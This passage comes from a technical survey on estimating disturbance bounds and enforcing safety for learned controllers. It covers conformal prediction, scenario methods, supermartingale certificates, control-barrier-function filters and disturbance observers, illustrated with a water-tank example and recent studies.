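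Most published experiments beyond the design value are tests without proofs. *MAGICS* (2024) tested two controllers on a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. Both had trained in simulation with tugging forces of at most 50 N, and a person then tugged the real robot from different angles. The new controller kept the robot upright for the whole 25-second test, with a peak force above 120 N. The baseline controller, from an earlier method called ISAACS, failed at a peak below 120 N. Since both had trained with the same force limit, the extra force a controller can withstand can't be predicted from that limit alone. A few tugs by one person also can't establish that 120 N is a safe limit, because a longer pull or one from another direction might topple the robot at a lower force.

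So and colleagues varied the assumed disturbance bound in a simulation where a robot with a top speed of 0.6 m/s had to cross a crowd of five agents. The agents normally moved at 0.9 m/s, and an adversary could briefly push one towards the robot. Conventional robust filters trained with a small bound gave too little protection, while those trained with a large one often prevented the robot from reaching the other side. The filter based on total disturbance balanced safety and reaching the other side better than the conventional filters did at any bound they tried.

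In another of their tests, six simulated robots had to swap places while their motors responded late, a delay absent from training. The conventional robust filter was competitive at moderate delays but much worse at longer ones. Tests at one or two moderate delays would have missed this drop, so an engineer should keep increasing the disturbance until the controller fails.

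## Estimating the disturbance bound from data

W sometimes follows from physics. For example, the tank's inlet pipe may be able to raise the level by at most 0.4 cm per step. A leak, a gust of wind or the error of a learned model has no such obvious limit, so engineers estimate the limit from records. For the tank, each record gives one disturbance, w = x' - x - u. If the error falls from 3 to 2.4 cm while the pump removes 1 cm, then w was 0.4 cm. This calculation uses two sensor readings, so if each can be off by 0.25 cm, the computed w can be off by 0.5 cm.

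The largest recorded disturbance is only a lower bound on W, because the next one may be larger. Every estimation method therefore adds an assumption about unrecorded disturbances, and the safety guarantee depends on that assumption.

### Set-membership estimation

Part of the uncertainty often comes from an unknown constant in the plant's equations. Suppose the tank's pump delivers an unknown fraction s of the commanded flow, so that x' = x + su + w, and that |w| ≤ 0.3. Set-membership estimation keeps every value of s consistent with all the records. If the level falls by 0.75 cm while the pump drains at full power, s is between 0.45 and 1.05. If it falls by 1.1 cm on another such step, s is between 0.8 and 1.4. Only values from 0.8 to 1.05 are consistent with both records. A proof that covers every s in that range also covers the real pump, without a probabilistic argument. *Data-Driven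 Synthesis of Robust Positively Invariant Sets from Noisy Data* (2026) uses bounds of this kind, which hold for every linear model consistent with the data.

The calculation needs a bound on w as an input, and the survey *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) treats this bound as known. Set-membership estimation can therefore reduce the uncertainty about the pump, but it can't provide W.

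The data sometimes contradict a bound that is too small. With |w| ≤ 0.1, the two records would require s to be between 0.65 and 0.85 and also between 1.0 and 1.2, which is impossible. But data can also be consistent with a bound that is too small. If a pump at full strength lowers the level by 0.75 cm and then by 0.85 cm, the same bound puts s between 0.75 and 0.85, a narrow range that excludes the true value of 1.

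*Beyond Bounded Noise* (Brändle, Chatzikiriakos et al., 2026) replaces the hard bound with the assumption that the disturbances are independent, average zero, have a known variance and rarely take extreme values. The resulting range contains the true constants with a probability that the engineer chooses. As data accumulate, the range eventually becomes empty if the assumed variance is too small, and it may never narrow to a single value if the variance is too large. The method needs independence because the data can't distinguish a disturbance that always equals a tenth of the pump's flow from a stronger pump. The width of the range is guaranteed to shrink only with the fourth root of the number of records, so a range ten times narrower may take 10,000 times as much data.

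### Gaussian-process error bounds

When the model lacks a whole function of the state, such as friction, an engineer can fit a *Gaussian process* to the recorded errors. The engineer also chooses a kernel, a formula for how closely the errors at two states should resemble each other. The fit produces an estimate μ(x) of the missing function g(x), and a standard deviation σ(x) that is small near recorded states and large elsewhere. With probability at least 1 - δ, the following then holds at every state in the region:

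|g(x) - μ(x)| ≤ aσ(x), with a = C + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

R measures the noise in the records, γ measures how much we can learn about g from them, and C is an assumed limit on g's complexity, measured with the kernel. With C = 2, R = 0.2, γ = 5 and δ = 0.01, the multiplier a is about 2.9. The error is then at most 0.15 cm where σ is 0.05 cm, and at most 1.46 cm where σ is 0.5 cm. The tank's pump can't cancel a disturbance as large as 1.46 cm. This disturbance bound varies with the state, like the one Wei and colleagues used, but it is large wherever data are missing.

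The engineer cannot get C from the data, and so must guess how smooth the disturbance is instead of how large it is. Random disturbances that differ from step to step need a separate allowance.

In *Safety verification of discrete-time stochastic systems*, Mathiesen (2026) used a Gaussian process to learn how a simple simulated vehicle moves, then removed every choice of heading that weakened the safety certificate too much. This left 39.5 per cent of the choices with 500 records, 40.1 per cent with 1,000 and 49.5 per cent with 1,500. The proved probability of staying safe for 100 steps was about 99 per cent each time, so the extra data mainly gave the controller more headings to choose from.

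### The scenario approach

The *scenario approach* uses N independent records from one distribution. The engineer solves a convex optimisation problem whose constraints must hold for every record. For the tank, the problem is to find the smallest W with |w| ≤ W in all N records, so the answer is simply the largest one. A theorem that Mathiesen also uses limits how misleading the records can be. The chance that a new disturbance breaks the constraints with probability above ε is at most

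β = Σ C(N, i) εⁱ(1 - ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to d - 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i records out of N, and d is the number of unknowns in the problem.

If W is the only unknown, β is (1 - ε)ᴺ. For ε = 1 per cent and β of one in a million, the engineer needs 1,375 records. Using separate upper and lower limits adds a second unknown and raises the number to 1,661. Greater confidence requires relatively few extra records, since a β of one in a billion takes only 2,062 for a single unknown. Reducing ε requires many more, because N grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε.

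A bound that holds with 99 per cent probability at each step gives weak protection over a long run. The chance that 1,000 independent disturbances all respect it is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004 per cent. If a disturbance exceeds the bound, the system may still stay in the safe set, but the theorem no longer applies. To keep the chance of any exceedance at 1 per cent over 1,000 steps, ε must be about 0.00001, which takes about 1.37 million records at the same 99.9999 per cent confidence.

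### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces independence with a weaker assumption, that past and future disturbances are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The engineer takes the k-th smallest of the n recorded sizes, where k is (1 - α)(n + 1) rounded up. The next disturbance is no larger than this value with probability at least 1 - α. With 99 records and α = 1 per cent, k is 99, so the bound is the largest record. With 98 records, k is still 99, which exceeds the number of records, so there is no finite bound.

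The same reasoning applies to many future steps. Among n recorded and m future disturbances, the largest is equally likely to be in any position, so the probability that it is one of the future ones is m/(n + m), ignoring ties. To keep this probability to 1 per cent over 1,000 future steps, the engineer needs 99,000 recorded disturbances, which she could collect in under 14 hours at two readings per second.

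This 1 per cent is an average over all the recordings the engineer might have made. If the disturbances are independent, about 14 per cent of those recordings give a bound whose true risk over 1,000 steps is above 2 per cent. The scenario approach needs more data because its guarantee applies to nearly every recording. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) similarly objects that methods that control risk only on average can fail for a particular controller.

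*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) treats each run as one record and keeps only its largest error. The errors within a run may depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. For the tank, 99 runs of 1,000 steps give a bound that the next run exceeds with probability at most 1 per cent. This again takes 99,000 steps of data, but the assumption is weaker. The guarantee covers only one further run. Over the next 100 runs, the chance that at least one exceeds the bound can be as high as 100/199, or about half.

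Jahanshahi and Chen apply this to the error in estimating the state from partial measurements. To cover the time between readings, they also assume known limits on the disturbance and on how fast the estimation error grows. Their probabilistic guarantee therefore relies on hard bounds from another source.

### Weather that persists and controllers that change

Disturbances recorded close together are rarely exchangeable with later ones, because weather, leaks and wear persist. Suppose the net inflow to the tank is constant during each day and varies from day to day. Then 99,000 readings from a single day provide one useful value, and tomorrow's value has a one-half chance of being larger, not a 1 per cent chance. If a leak is slowly growing, tomorrow's value will certainly be larger.

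Retraining the controller can also change the disturbances it encounters, because friction and model error depend on the state and the input, and the new controller may visit different states. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) calls this an *endogenous distribution shift*. In its setting, other agents react to the controlled vehicle, so they move differently once the vehicle's controller becomes more cautious.

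Even adding a safety margin can invalidate the data behind that margin. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model predicts that x changes at the rate u, while the true rate is -(1 + x)u. States with x ≥ 0 are safe, and each run starts between 0 and 1. A controller that always outputs -0.3 pushes x upwards and is safe in every run. Over runs of length 2, the model's error stays within 1.34 in 90 per cent of runs. An engineer then designs a new controller to tolerate errors up to 1.34. Near x = 0, it applies a large positive input, which would raise x if the model were right but actually lowers it. The error now exceeds 1.34 in every run, and every run becomes unsafe. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but the circularity is general, because the engineer estimates the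 margin from errors that depend on the controller, and the controller depends on the margin.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle this by changing the margin gradually. If r is the current margin and q is the bound estimated from runs with the current controller, the next margin r' must satisfy

r' ≥ q + κ|r' - r|,

where κ limits how much the model's error can grow for each unit of change in the margin. With r = 1, q = 0.87 and κ = 0.3, the next margin is 0.9 instead of 0.87. They also guard against an unlucky recording. With 200 runs, ordinary conformal prediction would use the 181st smallest error for a 90 per cent bound. They use the 198th, which makes them at least 95 per cent sure that this particular recording is good enough.

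The method was tested on a simulated vehicle in a maze with 17 obstacles. Each of the 20 rounds used 200 runs to set the margin and 500 to test it. The target was for the error to stay within the margin in at least 90 per cent of runs.

| How the margin was set | Runs with the error within the margin |
|---|---|
| Once, at the start | 66.8% |
| Again each round, with no allowance for the change | 87.2% |
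| Again each round, with the allowance | 99.8% |

In the maze, no run left the safe set under any of the three methods, so the methods differed in the validity of the bound but not in safety. On a pendulum, setting the margin once also worked well. The proof that the margin settles requires κ to be below one third, but the calculated value of κ can grow exponentially with the length of the run, so the method is best suited to short runs.

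The engineer can also reweight the old records. If the old controller spent 2 per cent of its time above 5 cm and the new one will spend 20 per cent there, each record from that region counts ten times as much. The engineer has to know these ratios, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that they are hard to estimate when there are many variables. It therefore caps the ratio in advance and limits how far the new controller may depart from the old one. Reweighting does not help in a region that the old controller never visited.

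Another option, described in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), is to enlarge the conformal bound to cover every distribution within some distance of the recorded one. If a new controller changes no event's probability by more than half a percentage point, a 99.5 per cent bound from the old records is still a 99 per cent bound. If the change can be a full percentage point, even a 99.99 per cent bound from the old records can't guarantee 99 per cent. The permitted distance is an assumption that data from the old controller can't confirm.

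### Supermartingale certificates

Instead of reducing the records to one number W, an engineer can put the whole distribution of disturbances into the proof. The certificate is then a function B that satisfies these conditions:

- B is never negative, and B(x) ≥ 1 at every unsafe state.
- B(x) ≤ η at every starting state.
- From every safe state x, the expected value of B at the next step is at most B(x) + c.

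Mathiesen proves that the plant then stays safe for K steps with probability at least 1 - (η + cK) if the disturbances at different steps are independent.

A quantity whose expected next value never exceeds its current value is called a *supermartingale*. A gambler's money in fair games is an example. A gambler who starts with 1 cent and can't borrow has at most a 1 per cent chance of ever reaching a dollar, however long the games continue. If c is zero, B behaves like the gambler's money, where η is the starting sum and reaching an unsafe state corresponds to reaching a dollar. If c is positive, adding c to B for every remaining step gives a supermartingale with a starting value of η + cK. Unlike the barrier functions for a hard bound, B may rise under some disturbances as long as its average next value is low enough.

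For the tank, suppose w has a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3 cm, and the level starts at its target. With B = (x/10)², the expected increase is largest at x = 0, where it is 0.09/100, so c = 0.0009. Over 1,000 steps, the proved probability of safety is 10 per cent. With B = (x/10)⁴ and the hand-designed law, the expected increase is largest when the error is about 0.27 cm, where it is about 0.029/10,000. This lowers c to about 0.0000029 and raises the proved probability to 99.7 per cent. The tank is the same in both calculations, so a low figure may mean only that the certificate is poor. Mathiesen traces much of the looseness to the term cK, which counts the largest expected increase at every step, whatever state the plant is in.

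### Checking the expected value for a neural network

Lechner, Žikelić, Chatterjee and Henzinger extended counterexample-guided training to certificates of this kind. Their method trains the controller and the certificate as two networks and checks the certificate on a grid of states. At each grid point, the verifier divides the possible disturbances into cells, computes an upper bound on the certificate's next value for each cell, and averages these bounds, weighted by the cells' probabilities. This average is an upper bound on the expected next value, and it must be lower than the current value by more than the certificate condition can vary between neighbouring grid points. Any point that fails this check goes back into the training data.

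In the tank example, averaging over cells gives a tighter bound than using the worst case. Suppose w is uniform between -0.6 and 0.6 cm, the level error is 5 cm, and the pump removes 1 cm. If we split the range of w into three equal cells, the largest next errors in the cells are 3.8, 4.2 and 4.6 cm. The cells are equally likely, so the expected next error is at most the average of these, 4.2 cm. The true expected error is 4 cm, and a worst-case proof would have to use 4.6 cm.

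Their *reach-avoid* version proves that the plant reaches a target without first entering an unsafe state. The certificate is at most 1 at the start and at least M at unsafe states, and its expected value decreases until the plant reaches the target. The probability of success is then at least 1 - 1/M with no time limit, so M = 100 gives at least 99 per cent. The guarantee does not cover what happens after the plant arrives. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) surveys related certificates for other tasks, such as returning to a region repeatedly. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) obtains the same 1 - 1/M bound for plants in continuous time, and trains the controller and certificate together so that a failed certificate shows how to change the controller.

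Mathiesen replaces the grid with the linear bounds and branch-and-bound that network verifiers use. When disturbances are unbounded, the program divides most of their distribution into bounded cells and assigns the tails the largest possible value of B. On a plant with polynomial equations, a neural certificate proved a safety probability of 99.2 per cent, while the best sum-of-squares certificate reached 68.1 per cent. On a simple car, the neural certificate proved 87.0 per cent, and the sum-of-squares method found no certificate. With the same linear bounds on a fixed grid, the proved probability was zero on every benchmark. These plants had no learned controller. In principle, adding one would put another network into the same calculation, loosening the bounds and lengthening the search.

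When the distribution is unknown, Mathiesen combines the certificate with the scenario approach. The program caps B at 1 and requires the condition to hold with a slack of ε/(1 - ε) for all but a fraction ε of disturbances. The slack is just enough to offset the rare disturbances that might raise B to 1. For a simulated vehicle in a gust of wind, the program proved a 60.6 per cent probability of safety over 10 steps with the states divided into 18 regions, and 99.5 per cent with 150. The chance that the recorded disturbances produce an invalid guarantee is at most one in a billion, provided they are independent and come from the distribution that the vehicle will face.

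### Allowing for errors in the distribution

An estimated distribution can be wrong, just as an estimated W can. A *distributionally robust* proof requires the condition on B to hold for every distribution near the estimated one. A common measure of nearness is the *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how finding the worst case over infinitely many distributions can become a finite convex problem when the estimate consists of finitely many records. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) uses the fact that, for a given number of records, one can set the distance large enough to include the true distribution with any chosen confidence.

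The choice of distance strongly affects the estimated risk from rare events. For the tank, even a Wasserstein distance of 0.05 cm allows an adversary to turn 1 in 220 disturbances into pushes of 11 cm, because 11/220 = 0.05. Over 1,000 steps, the tank would then overflow with probability about 99 per cent. If the distance is instead a root mean square, which penalises long moves more heavily, the same 0.05 cm allows an 11 cm push only about once in 48,000 steps, and the risk falls to about 2 per cent.

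*Data-driven Koopman MPC using Mixed Stochastic-Deterministic Tubes* (2025) also allows for errors in the records. It estimates each disturbance from a measured transition near the plant's equilibrium, bounds the resulting error, and includes that error in the robust calculation.

### Certainty over unlimited time

If disturbances can be arbitrarily large, no controller can guarantee that the tank stays safe forever. Suppose w is normal with a standard deviation of 2.5 cm. Even if the pump could always bring the level exactly to its target, the next disturbance would exceed 10 cm with a probability of about 0.006 per cent. The chance of surviving 100,000 steps is then at most 0.2 per cent, and it approaches zero as the number of steps grows. Mathiesen therefore states safety for a fixed number of steps.

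The exceptions are plants whose noise fades near the edge of the safe set, or whose controller can apply unlimited input to counteract it. Even for these plants, proofs can be wrong. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) cites a 2023 paper by So, Clark and Fan showing that a claimed guarantee of certain safety for one class of stochastic barrier functions does not hold.

This limit can be a product of the model. With a standard deviation of 0.3 cm, a 10 cm disturbance is more than 33 standard deviations from the mean, so its probability is too small to matter in practice. A pipe can also deliver only a limited amount of water in half a second, so a normal distribution is wrong about the extreme disturbances that make eternal safety impossible.

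### Hard bounds or probabilities

A hard bound is better when physics supports it, because the proof then holds even against an attacker and doesn't weaken with time or the number of machines. A 1 per cent risk per run may be acceptable for one tank, but a company with 1,000 tanks could expect up to ten failures each time they all run. Probabilities are also least reliable for the events that matter most, since even 99,000 records contain little information about a push that occurs once in a million steps.

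The case for using probabilities is strongest when the system can't be proved safe under any credible hard bound. A W that covers every conceivable leak would include leaks too large for the tank's pump to cancel, although such leaks may be extremely rare. A hard bound also gives the same weight to a steady push in the worst direction as to an ordinary mixture of pushes that mostly cancel out, so it can rule out states that are safe in practice.

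A safety proof can be combined with an estimate of how often disturbances exceed its bound. If a proof holds for W, and a disturbance exceeds W with probability at most p at each step, the chance of leaving the invariant within K steps is at most Kp, even if the disturbances depend on each other. With p = 0.00001, the risk over 1,000 steps is at most 1 per cent. For the tank, engineers could use pipe sizes to set the part of W that comes from inflow and outflow, and maintenance records to estimate the probability of a leak too large for the proof.

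## Enforcing the invariant at run time with an estimated disturbance

An engineer can also make a learned controller safe without proving anything about its network, by placing a program called a *safety filter* between the network and the plant. At each update, the filter passes on the network's input if it keeps the state in the invariant under every allowed disturbance. Otherwise, the filter substitutes an input that does. Because the filter runs during operation, it can also use measurements of the current disturbance, which a proof done beforehand can't.

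For the tank with W = 0.9, the filter can enforce the control envelope from earlier, |x + u| ≤ 9.1 with |u| ≤ 1. If the level error is 9.5 cm and the network outputs -0.1, the filter replaces this with -0.4, the nearest permitted input.

### The control-barrier-function program

In continuous time, engineers usually build the filter from a barrier function h, which is at most zero inside the invariant. They call h a *control barrier function* if every state in the invariant has at least one permitted input that satisfies the barrier condition. At each update, the computer finds the permitted input u closest to the network's proposal for which

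∇h(x)·f(x, u) + ‖∇h(x)‖W ≤ -λh(x).

Here f(x, u) is the plant's rate of change without disturbances. The robust term ‖∇h(x)‖W is the most that a disturbance of size W can add to the rate of change of h. In most mechanical plants, the input enters f linearly, so the optimization is a small quadratic program that a computer can solve at every update.

Suppose the tank's level changes at the rate u + d, with |d| ≤ 0.9 and h = x² - 100. The condition becomes 2xu + 1.8|x| ≤ λ(100 - x²). At x = 10, the pump must drain at 0.9 or more. A smaller λ makes the filter intervene earlier. At x = 9.5, the condition requires u ≤ -0.64 if λ = 0.5, but allows filling at up to 0.13 if λ = 2. Because the computer holds each input until the next update, the engineer must also add one of the sampling margins described earlier.

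### Monitors from a proved envelope

ModelPlex's original purpose was to check decisions at run time, though Teuber and colleagues used it to turn a proved envelope into a query for a network verifier. At run time, the computer evaluates the monitor formula on the network's proposed input. If the formula is false, the computer instead applies a fallback input that the envelope always permits. For the braking car, the formula for accelerating is the test "far", and the fallback is full braking.

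A monitor of this kind only accepts or rejects a proposed action. With full draining as the fallback, the tank's pump would go to -1 at x = 9.5, although -0.4 is enough. But the computer doesn't have to solve an optimisation problem, and ModelPlex supplies a proof that the formula matches the envelope.

With either design, the safety theorem is about the filter and the plant model, and it holds whatever the network outputs. Engineers can therefore retrain the network without repeating the proof, and they can use a network too large for any network verifier. As with any envelope, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the plant performs its task.

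### When no input is admissible

A filter fails mainly when no input satisfies all its conditions. With W = 1.1, the tank's filter requires the pump to drain at 1.1 when x = 10, which the pump can't do. The program then has no solution, but the computer still has to send the pump a command.

This can also happen when the disturbance bound is right but the filter protects the wrong set. If a car's filter checks only that the car won't reach the obstacle before the next update, like the faulty controller of Selvaraj and colleagues, it will report a problem only when it is too late to brake. A filter therefore needs a controlled invariant set that takes the actuator's limits into account, and finding one can be hard even for a system without a neural network.

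*Backup controllers* avoid the need for an explicit formula. Each is a simple law, such as full braking until the car stops, that brings the plant into a small set already known to be invariant. At each update, the computer simulates the backup controller from the current state. If the simulated path stays safe and ends in the small set, the current state is safe, because the backup controller could take over immediately. The filter allows only network actions that keep such a safe takeover possible. For the car, the simulation gives the same answer as the braking invariant.

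### Recovering the tank's last disturbance

The filters so far allow the disturbance to jump anywhere within its bound at every step. Wind, slopes and inflow often change more gradually. Suppose the tank's disturbance is at most 0.9 and changes by at most 0.1 from one step to the next.

After each step, the computer can recover the disturbance exactly, using the earlier formula w = x' - x - u. Call last step's value ŵ. The controller can cancel it by using u = -0.5x - ŵ, which gives

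x' = 0.5x + (w - ŵ).

The bracket is at most 0.1 in magnitude, so the smallest invariant interval shrinks from [-1.8, 1.8] to [-0.2, 0.2]. But at x = 0.2 with ŵ = 0.9, the pump has to drain at 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, its full power. Knowing the disturbance doesn't raise the pump's maximum power, so the limit of W = 1 remains.

The level also recovers slowly while the pump is cancelling a disturbance. At start-up there is no earlier disturbance to cancel, so a first disturbance of 0.9 raises the level from 0 to 0.9 cm. If the disturbance stays at 0.9, the pump has only 0.1 cm per step left to lower the level, which takes seven more steps to return to 0.2 cm.

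The estimate also lets a filter intervene less. At x = 9.5 with ŵ = 0.2, the next disturbance is at most 0.3, so the filter can let the pump fill at up to 0.2 instead of making it drain at 0.4. This is safe only if the rate bound holds. If a pipe bursts and the disturbance jumps to 0.7, a pump filling at 0.2 takes the level to 10.4 cm and the tank overflows, even though 0.7 is within W. A filter using only W would have kept the level at 9.8 cm.

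Sensor errors remove much of the benefit. If each reading may be off by up to 0.25 cm, the smallest interval the same calculation proves invariant is [-1.45, 1.45], compared with [-2.05, 2.05] for the original law with the same sensor.

### Disturbance observers

In continuous time, the computer would need the plant's exact rate of change to recover the disturbance, and calculating this from noisy readings amplifies the noise. A *disturbance observer* instead runs the plant model alongside the plant and adjusts its estimate according to the gap between them. For the continuous tank, the observer keeps a simulated level ξ and uses

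d̂ = g(x - ξ), where ξ changes at the rate u + d̂.

The estimate d̂ then changes at the rate g(d - d̂), so it moves towards the true disturbance at a speed set by the gain g. If the disturbance changes by at most r per second and the estimate starts within e₀ of it, the error after t seconds is at most

e₀ exp(-gt) + (r/g)(1 - exp(-gt)).

As the starting error dies out, the error bound approaches r/g. A higher gain makes r/g smaller but passes more sensor noise into the estimate. In the barrier condition, the engineer adds d̂ to the plant's rate of change and replaces W in the robust term with the error bound.

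This is the basis of a filter for a two-wheeled balancing robot in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (Fikri, 2026). A single wheel torque must keep the robot within 8 cm of its starting point and its lean within 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees). These two limits can conflict, because the torque that brings the wheels back under a leaning body also moves the robot along the floor.

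Torque affects position only through acceleration, so the filter restricts how fast the robot may approach each position limit. For example, its outward speed in m/s may be at most 8 times the remaining distance in meters, which is 0.08 m/s when the robot is 1 cm from the limit. The filter allows only torques that preserve these speed restrictions under every disturbance within the error bound. Since there is only one input, each restriction sets either a lower or an upper limit on the torque, so the allowed torques form an interval. The filter picks the torque in this interval nearest to the main controller's output. Computing it took 11 microseconds per update, compared with 267 for a general-purpose solver.

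In the hardest simulated test, a force rose to 12 N and then faded, and the motor could deliver at most 1.18 N·m. Fikri assumed that the force changes by at most 65 N per second, slightly above its true peak of about 60. With a gain of 120 per second, the observer's error settles below 0.54 N, apart from the effect of model errors, which a higher gain doesn't remove. The filter kept the robot within its limits for all 16 combinations of model errors. At the tightest moment, the filter needed at least 1.173 N·m, which left 0.007 N·m, less than 1 per cent of the motor's torque, to spare. Perfect knowledge of the disturbance and the model errors would have increased this margin only to 0.054 N·m.

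A filter that assumed a fixed bound of 12 N had no admissible input even at the start. But this comparison favours the observer, because Fikri also assumed that the observer's first estimate was within 0.85 N of the true force. If the initial uncertainty had been 12 N, the filter using the observer would have had no admissible input at the start either. By the formula above, the uncertainty takes about 27 milliseconds to fall from 12 N to 1 N, and the filter needs an admissible input during that time too.

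The success also depended on a very accurate model. The model errors were at most 0.35 per cent of each coefficient, and the simulated robot obeyed linear equations. With the full nonlinear equations and no retuning, the filter completed only 8 of the 16 cases. In the other 8, no admissible torque remained after 1.8 to 2.6 seconds. The safety theorem assumes that an admissible torque exists at every moment, but Fikri doesn't prove this.

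### Backup controllers with an observer

A backup controller can supply an input when the main program has none, but simulating it requires a prediction of future disturbances. In *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2026) simulate the backup path assuming that the disturbance stays at its current estimate, and require the path to clear the boundary by a margin. After τ seconds, the disturbance may differ from that estimate by as much as the observer's current error plus rτ, so the margin must cover the effect of that difference on the path.

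Their simplest plant is an object moving along a line towards a boundary. Its controller can accelerate it by at most 1 in either direction, in the example's units. The disturbance is an acceleration of at most 0.08 that changes by at most 0.016 per second. The main controller is designed to always accelerate towards the boundary, and the backup controller brakes fully.

Estimating the disturbance tightens the bound on path error. If the observer's error has settled at 0.004, which a gain of 4 would achieve, the general formula from van Wijk and colleagues gives a path error of at most 0.10 after 2 seconds and 1.0 after 4 seconds. Without an estimate, the formula has to allow for any disturbance up to 0.08, and the bounds rise to 0.51 and 4.3. The formula is loose, since a constant push of 0.08 moves the object only 0.16 in 2 seconds. They note that tighter bounds exist for some plants, especially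 those whose backup controller draws neighbouring paths together.

In simulations, a backup filter that ignored the disturbance let the object cross the boundary. The filter with the observer prevented this and allowed higher speeds than a filter that always assumed the worst disturbance. If the observer-based filter's optimization program has no solution, the backup controller takes over, and the theory guarantees that this controller can keep the plant safe within its input limits.

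This guarantee requires more computation than an ordinary backup filter. For a plant with six state variables, the computer has to integrate 78 equations along each simulated path instead of 42. The backup controller must also keep its small set invariant under every disturbance up to the full size bound, so the observer doesn't eliminate the need for W. Van Wijk and colleagues suggest computing the size and rate bounds from simulations or tests, but a finite record can understate both r and W.

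### A robot arm with an unknown rate bound

In *Robust Operational Space Control with Conformal Disturbance Bounds for Safe Redundant Manipulation*, Liu, Zhang and Lin (2026) estimate the rate bound while the robot runs. They use a seven-joint Franka arm, and the computer updates its commands 1,000 times per second. An observer estimates the combined effect of friction, payload and model errors from the position of the arm's tip.

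To estimate the rate bound, the program compares measured and predicted accelerations and calculates how quickly the difference is changing. It then takes a high quantile of recent values, such as the 90th percentile, as in conformal prediction. This number replaces r in the observer's error bound, which the filter uses in its robust term, so the margin adjusts to how quickly the disturbance has recently been changing.

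The filter had to keep the arm's tip from crossing a line 0.3 m along one axis. With no disturbance estimate, the filter let the arm cross the line. It did better with the observer but no error bound, though the arm still crossed. With the adaptive error bound, the arm stayed on the safe side, and the filter was less conservative than versions with fixed bounds computed from earlier data.

A known rate bound guarantees safety under the model. Liu and colleagues conclude that, with the estimated bound, the arm stays safe with probability at least 1 - α if the rates in the window are exchangeable. Their calculation supports only the weaker claim that the bound covers the disturbance's rate of change at any single update with that probability. At 90 per cent and 1,000 updates per second, the rate could exceed the bound 100 times every second. Most of these excesses would be too brief to matter,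 but proving that the arm stays safe over a whole run requires an argument about all the updates together.

Exchangeability is also doubtful when conditions change suddenly. Liu and colleagues attached a partly filled water bottle to the moving arm in a test of tracking accuracy, but not in their safety test. The observer-based controller's mean squared error over the run was about 12 times smaller than that of a controller without compensation. But the sloshing water made the disturbance vary much more than before, so a window of earlier measurements would have given too small a bound at first.

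### Adaptive filters

An observer tracks a disturbance that keeps changing. If the unknown is instead a constant, such as the pump's true strength, an *adaptive filter* can permanently narrow the range of its possible values. The filter runs set-membership estimation during operation and enforces safety for every value not yet ruled out.

In the earlier tank example, the pump has an unknown strength s. The first record put s between 0.45 and 1.05, so when x = 10 the filter must drain at 0.67 or more for even the weakest possible pump to offset the worst disturbance of 0.3 cm. After the second record raises the lower limit to 0.8, draining at 0.375 is enough. Each update can only add permitted inputs, because an input that is safe for every value in the old range is also safe for every value in the narrower new one.

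This argument requires s to stay constant. If the pump wears, its strength may fall to a value the filter has already excluded. If the rate of wear is bounded, the engineer can widen the range at each step by the largest possible loss. If the pump loses at most 0.001 per step, the lower limit falls from 0.8 to 0.7 after 100 steps without useful measurements. Measurements taken while the pump is off don't help, because they contain no information about its strength.

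### Detecting that a bound has failed

ModelPlex can also produce a monitor for the plant, which checks whether the last change of state was possible under the model. For the tank, it checks that |x' - x - u| ≤ W. If this check fails, the disturbance has exceeded its bound or the model is wrong in some other way, for example because a pump is failing. A filter that relies on a rate bound also needs a check that the computed disturbance has changed by no more than 0.1 since the previous step.

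Such an alarm always comes after the disturbance has acted. If the level error is only 3 cm, the tank still has plenty of room, and the filter can switch to a more cautious setting. For the car on a wet road, the alarm may come too late to help. The monitor can't measure brake strength while the car is coasting, so it can detect the weaker braking only once the car brakes hard, and in the earlier example a crash was unavoidable by then.

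A bound on how fast the disturbance can grow makes an early warning possible. Suppose the tank's alarm goes off when the disturbance reaches 0.6, and the proof covers disturbances up to 0.9. The disturbance will take at least four more steps to exceed 0.9. During the first three, a pump at full power lowers the level by at least 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.6 cm.

Sensor errors make a monitor's results less conclusive. If readings may be off by 0.25 cm, the computed disturbance must be above 1.4 to prove that the true one exceeded 0.9. A lower alarm threshold catches more real failures but also causes false alarms, each of which may interrupt the plant's work.

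### An industrial filter

In September 2026, Hitachi announced a filter of this type for what it calls physical AI. Mynavi News reported that the company intends it for infrastructure such as factories, energy systems and railways, where stopping the machine at every sign of danger would disrupt operations. At the design stage, the system organises specifications into a graph of components and functions, which Hitachi uses to analyse hazards and extract safety constraints. During operation, a control-barrier-function program checks the AI's commands against limits on stopping margin, speed, acceleration and distance to obstacles, and makes the smallest correction needed to satisfy them. If no correction is enough, a safety device separate from the AI stops the system.

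In a simulation of automated vehicles moving among people, the filter reduced excessive stops by 89 per cent compared with a conventional emergency-stop system. That figure measures how well the system keeps running and isn't evidence of a lower accident rate. The announcement also didn't include a disturbance bound under which the corrections are sufficient. The separate device suits vehicles that are safe once they stop, but it doesn't suit the tank, where the water could rise with the pump switched off.

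### Filtering or proving first

A filter is more practical when the network is too large to verify or changes often. It only needs to find a safe input for the current state, whereas a network verifier has to check every state in the invariant. A filter that uses the estimated disturbance can also be less conservative when disturbances are small, while a proof done in advance has to allow for the worst disturbance within its bound.

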